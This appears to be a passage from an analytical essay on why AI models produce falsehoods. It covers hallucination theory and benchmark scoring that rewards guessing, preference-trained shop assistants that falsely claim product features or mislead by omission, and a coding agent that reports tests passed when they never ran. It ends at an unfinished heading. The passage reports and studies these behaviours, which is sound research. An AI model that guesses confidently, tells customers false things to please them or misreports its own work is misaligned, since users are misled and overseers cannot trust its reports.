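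A Louisiana case from May 2026 complicates this. The Straits Times reports that a law clerk had found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's motion. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr then found seven more quotations that were absent from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. It is unclear from the report whether these were new or left over from the first draft. Either way, the request to correct the errors gave the model a warning in its input that quotations in the draft were unreliable. A model with that warning can't be excused for missing information as one without it can, even if its activations gave no sign of doubt about any one quotation. The judge held the lawyer to a similar standard, writing that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", and fined him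 $1,000 for trusting output he could have checked. The narrow reading doesn't cover what a model should have known, so on that reading the seven quotations are still a mistake.

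## Guessing because tests reward it

A model that has learned of no court decision on a point of law could say so, but models often produce an answer anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

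Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some errors of this kind unavoidable. Later training fails to remove them because developers judge models by tests on which a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

### Why error-free text still produces errors

Pretraining adjusts a model until the probabilities it gives to pieces of text roughly match how often they occur. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones. They compare the model with a simpler system, a classifier that decides whether a statement is valid. Any language model can serve as such a classifier, so if the classification is hard, producing only valid statements must be hard too.

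The classifier takes a quiz. Half of the quiz consists of valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half consists of errors picked evenly at random from all plausible false statements. The language model "accepts" a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible false statements. If it gets a share $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ of the quiz wrong, the share of its own output that is false satisfies

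$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

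The factor of two applies to both kinds of quiz error. Each false statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz, but a model that accepts it produces it with a probability above $1/|E|$, more than twice as much. A model that rejects a valid statement produces it with a probability of at most $1/|E|$. If $\delta$ is small, the rejected statements have about the same total probability in the model as in the training distribution. The valid ones can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's probability, so the rest of that total goes to false statements.

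Suppose a model is asked equally often about the birthdays of 1,000 people and has learned 500 of those birthdays. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. For the other 500 people, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, so every date falls just below the cut-off. It therefore rejects half of the valid statements and gets 25% of the quiz wrong. By the formula, its error rate is at least $2 \times 0.25 - 1{,}000/364{,}000$, or about 49.7%. The true rate is 49.9%, because the model guesses half the time and a guess is right one time in 365.

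### Facts that appear once

A method that goes back to Alan Turing can estimate how many birthdays a model will fail to learn from its training text. Suppose a sample contains 100 mentions of birthdays, and 20 of them concern people who appear only that once. Then about 20% of further mentions will concern people who are not in the sample. A model trained on the sample can only guess their birthdays, so Kalai and colleagues expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the birthdays it saw once, but their number is used to estimate how many it never saw. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many times.

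The exact bound is a little weaker than the rule of thumb. If $sr$ is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, then with 99% probability

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; sr - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With $sr$ at 20%, 364 wrong dates and $\delta$ at zero, 100 million examples guarantee an error rate of 18.0%, one million guarantee only 7.7%, and ten thousand guarantee nothing. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model achieves an error rate close to $sr$, so the bound can't be much improved.

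This theorem assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that users ask about them as often as the training text mentions them. It explains invented birthdays better than invented references. People mention published work repeatedly, so few titles should appear only once, yet models often make titles up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

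The bound also applies only to models whose probabilities still match the training text. Kalai and Vempala used the same condition for an earlier version of the result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never invents a birthday, but it would be a terrible model of text, with a large $\delta$. Developers don't need a finished assistant to be a good model of text, so the theorem doesn't explain why assistants still guess after the later stages of training.

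### What a test rewards

On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a model with a probability $p$ of being right averages $p$ points by answering and none by declining. Guessing therefore scores better on average than declining whenever $p$ is above zero, even at 1 in 365. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that over thousands of questions, a model that guesses looks better on scoreboards than a careful one.

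Kalai and colleagues checked how common such scoring is in ten tests featured on four influential leaderboards, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. The model is told to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a made-up answer.

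This shows that the tests reward guessing, but not that they caused it. Developers rarely train directly on a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues say that scores influence the choice of data, algorithms and models, but OpenAI concedes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a more direct route, in which preference training pushes the assistant towards detailed fabrication if the reward model scores confident, detailed replies above accurate ones.

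### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Answering is then worth

$$p - L(1-p)$$

on average, which is positive when $p > L/(1+L)$. To make a model decline whenever its chance of being right is below some level $t$, the tester sets $L/(1+L) = t$ and solves for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

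A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of $0.75/0.25 = 3$, and a threshold of 90% needs $0.9/0.1 = 9$. (The 2025 paper mistakenly lists the penalty for 75% as 2, which would give a threshold of two-thirds.) The table gives the average score from answering.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 3 (threshold 75%) | Penalty 9 (threshold 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
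| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some national exams, such as India's JEE, use them. Kalai and colleagues add two proposals. The first, which they call an "open rubric", is to state the penalty in the question, because otherwise the question doesn't show whether a wrong answer loses points. The second is to add penalties to the tests that already dominate leaderboards, since a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

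### How often models guess

OpenAI's post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-mini (with reasoning) answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, so it scored slightly higher on accuracy despite making almost three times as many errors.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the research, repeats the comparison and tests GPT-5-mini with and without a stated rubric. Without one, the model got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong. When told that only correct answers earn credit, so it should guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, much like o4-mini. It answered about another 62% of the questions but gained only about 6 points of accuracy, so if its other answers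 stayed the same, it got roughly one in eleven of the extra ones right. By default, it was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer. The model evidently tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong, but more than half of its default answers were still wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also tested four frontier models in February 2026 and tried a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores and rounded to whole points.

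| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The check reduced both errors and accuracy in every model, so a developer who cares about the accuracy ranking has a reason not to use it. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks last on accuracy, but it overtakes GPT-5 and Grok 4 when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1.

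Stating that penalty in the prompt raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, even without the check. The models must have declined mostly on questions they would have got wrong, or else answered the rest more accurately, because declining at random would only have pulled their scores towards zero. At penalties of 3 and 9, though, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

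### Whether models follow a stated threshold

The improvement might come from the threshold or from a prompt that makes declining look acceptable. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate the two with 12 saved copies of small open models, from three to eight billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of short factual questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised that to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points, although a higher threshold should have made the models decline more.

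Moon found that, on up to 40% of questions, a model made combinations of decisions that no consistent policy could produce, such as declining to answer at a 50% threshold but answering at 90%. Moon also showed the models a candidate answer, told them its probability of being correct, stated the rule and asked whether to give the answer. Even with this information, they averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

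Larger models do better, though not well. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes tests on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an option to decline. According to Moon, the results show that confidence predicts when models decline and, in one model, causes it. But GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when its instructions set the threshold at only 10%. In *I-CALM* (2026), the prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering breaks even with declining at 70% confidence. Moon reports that the models responded far more to the reward for declining than to the size of the penalty for a wrong answer.

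Models can also be trained on a threshold rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) uses a rescaled version of the same rule. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The paper cautions that the rule "does not ensure that the model knows its true probability of success". The earlier attempts that Moon reviews had mixed results. Models trained for a single penalty did well when that penalty was high, but a model trained by reinforcement learning with the threshold in the prompt did not adjust its decisions to the threshold. In another study, training with abstention as an option could lead a model to always abstain.

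These results weaken the proposal more than the diagnosis. If mentioning the option to decline raises abstention this much, a leaderboard could reward a model for declining questions it can answer, unless the test also checks which questions it declines and whether it responds to the threshold. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so doing well when the penalty is explicit may not carry over to everyday questions. They also accept that sorting replies into right, wrong and declined ignores hedged answers such as "I would guess".

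### Whether the tests have changed

There is little sign that the main leaderboards have adopted the proposal. The 2026 article reuses the June 2025 survey of ten tests. The clearest change it cites is from a developer, Anthropic, whose report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. That amounts to a 50% confidence threshold, but Anthropic applies the penalty when scoring and doesn't state it in the prompt.

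Even when a benchmark separates wrong answers from declined ones, people may not use the distinction. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* described the ideal model as one that gives many correct answers and few wrong ones, and it gave "not attempted" its own grade. Developers still often report accuracy as the headline figure, and Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

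Kalai and colleagues write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, but the figures for newer models don't show a steady improvement. Live in the Future, a website that quotes these figures second-hand, gives hallucination rates on a test called AA-Omniscience of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, all of which their makers have since replaced. The rate is presumably the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, since the same table lists GPT-5.5's accuracy as 57%, which rules out its being wrong on 86% of all questions. If so, GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 6%, a pattern that accuracy scoring rewards.

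Giving models permission to decline helps some of them much more than others. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* describes a test in which 57 models classified invented species of microbe, with a prompt that allowed "NA" for unknown species. The models assigned an invented species to a category in 33.6% of replies, but individual rates ran from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters. gpt-5-nano did better than the larger gpt-5, at 2.5%, which fits OpenAI's remark that a small model can find it easier to know its limits, but the Llama model is small too.

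### Filing a guess

Tests can reward a model for guessing even if it doesn't know it is guessing, so the comparison with a student who knowingly bluffs on an exam can be misleading. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the most accurate. A version that always answers will tend to score higher than an equally well-informed version that sometimes declines, whether or not anything in it represents its chance of being right. The scoring argument therefore explains why guessing persists, but it is not evidence that the model knew it was guessing.

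On the narrow reading, a guess is a mistake, because a model that gives some probability to "15 June" and has no better answer has not marked that one as false or unwanted. The results for GPT-5 and Grok 4 complicate this, since both models did better once the prompt stated a penalty. They apparently had some information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and their default replies didn't use it. That supports the weaker charge, already considered for invented citations, that an unqualified answer misrepresents the model's own uncertainty, but it doesn't make the guess a known falsehood.

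On the broad reading, however, the guess is misalignment. Scoring "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer is a milder version of the faulty reward behind the GPT-4o update, even when the scores affect only which version of the model is released. Designers would not endorse the guessing either. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but accuracy scoring gives the last two the same mark.

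For some benchmark prompts the cause could be called extrinsic, meaning that it lies in surroundings the model was not told about, because these prompts don't state how bad an error would be. A guess is welcome in a quiz and unwelcome in a medical record, and the bare question may look the same in both. But this is a poor excuse for guessing Kalai's birthday, because that prompt told the model to reply only if it knew. GPT-5-mini also declined 63% of SimpleQA questions by default, without any stated penalty, so a model can learn a sensible default for users who don't specify one.

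A more serious reply is that only the model's confident tone is a fault of training. No amount of training could have taught it a birthday that its training text never mentioned, so the false date itself reflects a limit on capability. This is partly right, since the lower bound does rest on missing information, and punishing a model for not knowing a stranger's birthday would be pointless. But the bound applies to a pretrained model that has to match its training text, and a later version of that model can decline to answer. When DeepSeek-V3 replied with nothing but a date, there was hardly any tone to correct, and the fault was giving a date at all.

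There is some evidence that later training makes the fault worse. Moon compared copies of four model families saved before and after preference training, using multiple-choice questions, and measured overconfidence as the average probability a model gave to its chosen option minus its accuracy. Overconfidence rose by 9.3 points. The comparison is observational, and the probability of an option isn't the same as a confident manner, but ignorance alone wouldn't produce such a rise.

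The small models that Moon tested failed to apply the threshold even when the prompt supplied the probability, so they lack the skill of declining at the right moment, and better incentives wouldn't immediately provide it. The frontier models had more of that skill and used it when the prompt stated the stakes. The same invented birthday is therefore easier to excuse as a limit on capability in a three-billion-parameter model than in GPT-5. On the broad reading, the excuse fails for both, because developers can use the singleton rate to predict many of these errors from the training data, and an error that follows predictably from training has an intrinsic cause.

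## Sales talk without regard to truth

A model that invents a stranger's birthday has usually never learned the real one, but the assistants studied in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had the facts in their prompts. They recommended products in a simulated online shop, and after preference training they often told shoppers that a product had a feature when the product list showed that it didn't. Ignorance is a poor explanation for these claims. They could be lies, but Liang and colleagues favour what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech from someone who doesn't care whether it is true. If they are right, some harms are neither knowing nor innocent, and a choice between misalignment and mistake doesn't cover them.

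### What the assistants claimed

Each assistant's prompt told it to help customers decide and listed three products, such as microwave ovens, with eight features for each. The shopper could see only the prices, and asked for one particular feature. In each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, Liang and colleagues varied the cheapest product's entry for that feature, so that the feature was present, absent or unspecified, which made 3,600 versions. They chose the cheapest product because a shopper would be happiest to hear that it had the feature.

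They tested two small open-weight models from Meta, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after preference training that rewarded the shopper's immediate satisfaction. Another model read each reply and recorded what the reply claimed about the feature. The table shows the percentage of replies claiming the product had the feature.

| Entry in the assistant's list | Llama-2-7b before | Llama-2-7b after | Llama-3-8b before | Llama-3-8b after |
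|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 76.5 | 94.5 | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Feature unspecified | 22.3 | 79.1 | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Feature absent | 18.8 | 70.9 | 11.8 | 67.9 |

More than 80% of replies got the top satisfaction rating after training, an increase of 48%. A shopper who sees only prices can't tell a true "yes" from a false one, so the ratings couldn't penalise the false ones.

In one of the published conversations, a shopper wants a microwave with a quick-start button. The list shows that the $471 and $566 ovens have the button but doesn't specify whether the $377 oven does. Before training, Llama-3-8b reported this correctly but then recommended the $566 oven as the cheapest with the button. That is an ordinary mistake, since the model had both prices and compared them wrongly. After training, it told the shopper that all three ovens had the button and recommended the $377 one.

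The evidence about what information the model had is better here than for the Sydney reply, because the fact and the false claim about it occur in the same conversation. In the Sydney case, the correct answer came from a different conversation. But the network may not have registered the fact in the prompt as it wrote. Llama-3-8b claimed an absent feature 11.8% of the time even before this training, and some of those replies were probably misreadings. The reward was also cruder than OpenAI's, which includes a signal for correctness.

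### The liar and the bullshitter

Frankfurt distinguished lying from bullshit in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. A liar has to keep track of what he takes to be the truth in order to lead people away from it, while a bullshitter ignores the truth and chooses his words for their effect, whether or not they are true. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether that is so. Frankfurt concluded that "bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are", because a liar at least responds to the truth.

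Frankfurt also wrote, in a passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise". The bullshitter seems to be informing them while he is doing something else.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to ChatGPT in 2024. Wyatt sets out their definitions in *Output first*, a talk about the ensuing debate. Any utterance by a speaker who is indifferent to its truth is bullshit. It is "hard" bullshit if it is also intended to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, and "soft" if not. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that language models produce at least the soft kind. If a model has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it does, it aims to produce text that looks like a person's, which is often true only because people often write true things.

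*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) places the indifference to truth in the training rather than the speaker. Raters tend to reward replies that sound helpful and complete, so a model learns to sound sure whether or not it has grounds. DeVilling calls the result "bullshit without bullshitter", since the definition requires only a process that rewards claims for convincing people. In one example, a commercial model without access to a clock gave the time in Tokyo as 3:47 PM. When the user objected that it had no real-time access, it agreed and apologised. DeVilling takes this to show that honesty requires prompting. But a model that gives way to users would also have apologised, so the apology is weak evidence that it could already have given the correct caveat.

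### Comparing claims with beliefs

Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference. They put a separate question to the model, asking whether a product had the feature, and took the probability of "yes" as the model's belief, $p$. The claim $y$ is 1 if the assistant told the shopper that the feature was there and 0 if it told them the opposite. Their Bullshit Index is

$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

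Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief for products where it said yes, $\mu_0$ is the average where it said no, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of yes claims. The correlation $r$ is near 1 when claims follow beliefs and near 0 when they are unrelated, so a high index means the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

Suppose an assistant sells ten ovens, five of which have a quick-start button. Its belief that an oven has the button is 0.9 for those five and 0.1 for the others, so $\sigma_p$ is 0.4. If it claims that those five and one other have the button, $\mu_1$ is 0.77, $\mu_0$ is 0.1 and $q$ is 0.6, which makes $r$ about 0.82 and the index 0.18. If it claims that those five and four others have it, $r$ drops to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67, though its beliefs are the same.

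In the shop, the index rose by 0.285 after preference training, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The model made most of the extra claims when its belief that the product had the feature was low. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had lost its commitment to reporting the truth, rather than become confused about the products. This is good evidence against ignorance as the explanation, but the belief question allowed only "yes" or "no", so the model couldn't say that it didn't know when a feature was unspecified.

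The index is much less useful for telling indifference from lying. Liang and colleagues treat a correlation near −1 as a sign of lying, but an assistant would get that only by denying the features its products had and claiming the ones they lacked. Salespeople have no reason to lie that way. A seller who lies to please customers says a product has the feature they want whether or not it does, and so does a seller who never checks. Both would have an index close to 1.

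Liang and colleagues also report indices of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios in which assistants play 100 different roles, many of them in sales. These figures deserve little weight. The correlations printed next to them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87, so there must be an error. Correlations a tenth as large would match the reported indices. The calculation also used only scenarios whose prompts stated a drawback of the product. A model's belief in a drawback that its prompt always mentions probably varies little, which leaves little variation for its claims to correlate with.

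### How the replies misled

Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini check the misleading replies for four kinds of bullshit. They then used a regression to estimate how much each kind harmed shoppers, measured by the value shoppers got from their choices. Each effect in the table is the change in that value when a reply contains one kind and the other three stay the same.

| Kind | Meaning | Increase after training | Effect before | Effect after |
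|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent praise without content | 39.8% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | 26.8% | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without support | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

Neither figure for empty rhetoric differs reliably from zero, and neither does the figure for weasel words after training. Paltering became more common and nearly twice as harmful.

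People often disagree about these labels. When ten people judged each of 30 replies from BullshitEval, their agreement ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. o3-mini matched the majority on 90% of the replies for unverified claims but only 70% for paltering, though it always matched the majority when at least 80% of the people agreed. The estimate for paltering, the most harmful kind, therefore depends on some of the less reliable labels.

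Paltering is also a problem for the claim that the assistants were indifferent to the truth, because a speaker who misleads with true statements has to know which statements are true. In another of the published conversations, a shopper wants a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two models are listed with the filter, the cheaper at $302, and a third, at $268, has no entry for it. Before training, Llama-3-8b recommended the $302 model. After training, it called the $268 model the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised it for being bagless. The hedge is defensible, and it suggests that the missing entry still affected the reply. A seller who ignored the list might just have said that the filter was there, as Llama-3-8b did with the microwave.

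A less suspicious possibility is that training removed mentions of the gap because replies that included them scored badly, and nothing in the model chose true words in order to mislead. o3-mini would label the reply as paltering whether or not the model made that choice.

### Replies to the charge of indifference

Some critics deny that a model can be indifferent to truth. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, on Springer Nature Communities, objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents. Fisher argues more carefully that if indifference is a state of mind, a mindless machine doesn't have it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer that indifference is only the lack of an attitude, and a mindless machine can certainly lack one. Fisher objects that the model then doesn't count as a speaker either, and can no more be accused of speaking without regard to truth than the wind when it makes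 a noise like "shhh" in the trees.

Fisher's solution is to drop the mental vocabulary. On her account, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether its claim is true. Bullshitting therefore depends on how a model produces an answer, and models can avoid it. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. A month later, it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record. Fisher suspects that ChatGPT had started to check its answers, but new training could have changed the answer without adding a check.

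Liang and colleagues respond to the same worry by redefining belief and intent for models. They reject Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu's earlier proposal to define a model's bullshit by its designers' intentions. Instead, they define a model's "effective belief" as how it internally represents reality, and its "effective intent" as the set of outcomes it prioritises. This makes the charge of bullshit testable, but the test depends on how well the question put to the model measures its belief, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

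Another reply, which Wyatt attributes to Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), is that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so calling them wholly indifferent to it is misleading. Pandey's heads and the internal signals for unfamiliar names support this reply. These findings rule out the strong version of the charge, on which a model has nothing to be indifferent to. A weaker version remains, because a network can contain a signal for truth that has little influence on a particular answer. In Frankfurt's sense, a person who could easily find out the truth and doesn't bother is still bullshitting.

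Gunkel and Coghlan prefer to judge the output rather than the process behind it. Wyatt develops this into a definition, on which a claim offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. By this definition, a list of invented articles is bullshit and a useful critique of a draft is not. Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to call both bullshit, because the same process produced them. Wyatt's definition suits a user who wants to know whether to rely on an answer. It doesn't help with the "knowingly" test, because an honest mistake that wastes a shopper's time also counts as bullshit.

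Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, finds that earlier critics had not fully answered Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms. He argues that Hicks et al.'s view has implausible implications and that a model is better understood through its function. This doesn't settle how the shop assistants should count, since they had two functions that diverged. They were prompted to help customers choose but rewarded in training for satisfying them.

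### Whether the reply, the model or the reward is indifferent

The shop data allow a rough test of DeVilling's idea that the indifference is in the reward. If the reward depends only on whether a reply says yes, the formula from Shapira and colleagues implies that training multiplies the odds of a yes by the same factor, whatever the product list contains. For Llama-3-8b, a factor of 16 comes close to the observed results.

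| Entry in the assistant's list | Yes before training | Yes if the odds rise 16-fold | Yes after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 80.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 68.2% | 67.9% |

For Llama-2-7b, a factor of 11 gives 97.3%, 75.9% and 71.8%, while the observed values are 94.5%, 79.1% and 70.9%. This is weak evidence because the factor was chosen to fit three numbers, and some of the gaps are larger than the measurement error. But the comparison shows that a reward that doesn't depend on truth could produce most of this change, without training that specifically taught the models to deceive.

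A model trained on such a reward can still be sensitive to the truth. A wholly indifferent assistant would say yes equally often whatever the entry was, but after training, Llama-3-8b still said yes 30 points more often when the feature was present than when it was absent. But the link between the list and the claim, which Liang and colleagues measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. "Indifferent" therefore describes the reward well but the trained model only roughly.

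A single reply is harder still to describe. "All three ovens have the button" could come from a misreading, a lie, or a process in which the list made no difference. Calling the model indifferent is a claim about what it would have written if the facts had been different, which nobody can check from one conversation.

DeVilling's account of rewards also goes too far when it describes commercial training as a landscape "where truth carries no gradient". That description fits shoppers who can't see the product list, but the raters Sharma and colleagues studied favoured truthful replies as well as agreeable ones.

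### Telling indifference from lying and from ignorance

Ignorance is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can give the model the fact and see whether the false claims stop. After training, Llama-3-8b's false claims fell only from 84.5% to 67.9% when the list showed a feature as absent instead of leaving it unspecified. If the model were merely uninformed, one would expect a larger drop.

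To tell lying from indifference, researchers need evidence that the truth affects how the assistant deceives. A liar has to work around bad facts, so a lying assistant should write differently about an oven that lacks the button than about one that has it, even when it says that both have it. It might give fewer details or change the subject sooner. An indifferent assistant should write the same pitch for either oven. Researchers could compare the two sets of replies using the conversations that Liang and colleagues already have, although an occasional difference might come from the part of the model that still tracks the truth.

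Warning the seller that the customer will check the specifications before paying should also help distinguish a liar from an indifferent seller. The liar has reason to change only the false claims, while the indifferent seller, who treats true and false claims alike, would become more cautious about all of them.

The most direct test looks inside the network. If a probe for "this product lacks the feature" is active while the assistant claims the feature, the assistant is unlikely to be ignorant of the truth. Researchers could then switch the signal off. If the whole reply stays the same, the signal wasn't guiding it, which fits indifference. If the evasions disappear, the model was using the truth to hide it, as Frankfurt's liar does. Liang and colleagues asked their models about their beliefs but did not examine the models' internals.

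Written reasoning might offer an easier clue, since a model that mentions the missing filter and then plans around it is hard to call indifferent to the truth. But reasoning that doesn't mention the filter would prove little, because a network can use information that it doesn't write down. Asking models to reason before answering did not make them more truthful on BullshitEval, and in GPT-4o-mini it raised paltering by 11.5% and empty rhetoric by 20.9%.

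### Whether the third category is needed

On the broad reading, a third category doesn't change the classification. The false claims come from training that rewarded satisfaction, so, like GPT-4o's flattery, they are misalignment as long as the developer didn't want them, whether the assistant was lying, indifferent to the truth or misreading its list.

On the narrow reading, an assistant that registers that the feature is absent and claims it anyway is a candidate for misalignment, while one that misreads its list has made a mistake. An indifferent assistant hasn't represented its claim as false, so its claim also counts as a mistake. The best argument for making indifference a separate category is that calling these claims mistakes suggests correcting them by giving the assistant the facts, which the shop experiment shows does little.

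The practical argument against using indifference to truth as a category is that most of the evidence for it comes from rates over thousands of replies, while people usually have to classify a harm from one. A rate can show that a model's claims no longer track the facts it has, but some of the replies counted may still be lies or misreadings. The category is therefore better suited to describing a trained model, or the reward that shaped it, than to classifying a single false sentence about a microwave.

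We also can't infer the developer's intent from an assistant's indifference to truth. The shop's prompt told the assistant to help customers, so its false claims went against instructions. In BullshitEval, one prompt makes the assistant a car salesperson "trying to sell" a used car that misfires. GPT-4o-mini mentioned the misfires and the car's minor accidents, but said the engine might be "an easy fix" and praised the colour at length. Telling assistants to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's raised unverified claims by 26.1% in GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of that bullshit may be what the operator asked for, in which case the assistant harmed the customer by following instructions.

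## Reporting work that was never done

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a file editor, a browser or a command line. When it reports work it never did, it contradicts a record of its own actions, much as the shop assistants contradicted a product list in their prompts. The software that runs the agent, called the harness, adds each command and its result to the model's context, the text the model uses to compute its next words. That record is usually still in the context when the agent reports on its work. Anyone who has the record can therefore check whether the report is false, and often whether the model had the means to know it.

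### Tests that never ran

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a faulty date calculation and run the project's 42 tests. The agent changes two lines and tries to run the tests, but the command fails because the testing program isn't installed. It then changes one more line and writes, "I've fixed the bug and all 42 tests pass."

The fix may be good, and the tests might have passed if they had run. The report is still false, because it gives a result that nobody obtained. The error message was also in the model's input when it generated the report.

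A model can still overlook something in its context. How easily it could do so depends on what the log contains.

| What the log contains | What the model must do to notice the conflict |
|---|---|
| A test run with three failures | Read an entry that contradicts the report |
| An error message instead of a test run | Read an entry and infer that no test ran |
| No attempt to run the tests | Notice that an entry is missing from a log that may be very long |
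| Nothing from the testing stage, because the harness cut it | Nothing would help, unless the harness marked the cut |

An investigator can test whether the model could tell that the tests never ran by copying the conversation at the point where it is about to write its report. In one set of copies, the model writes the report as usual. In the other, the investigator asks, "Did the tests run?" Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 reports claim the tests passed, while 97 of 100 answers to the question are "no". Both sets contain the same log, so trouble reading it could explain about three of the false reports but not all twenty. The question might make the model check something it would not have checked while writing the report, so the result shows only that the model could get the answer from the log. A probe trained on the model's activations to distinguish logs with a test run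 from logs without one could add evidence about what the network represented as it wrote "pass".

### o3 and the laptop it did not have

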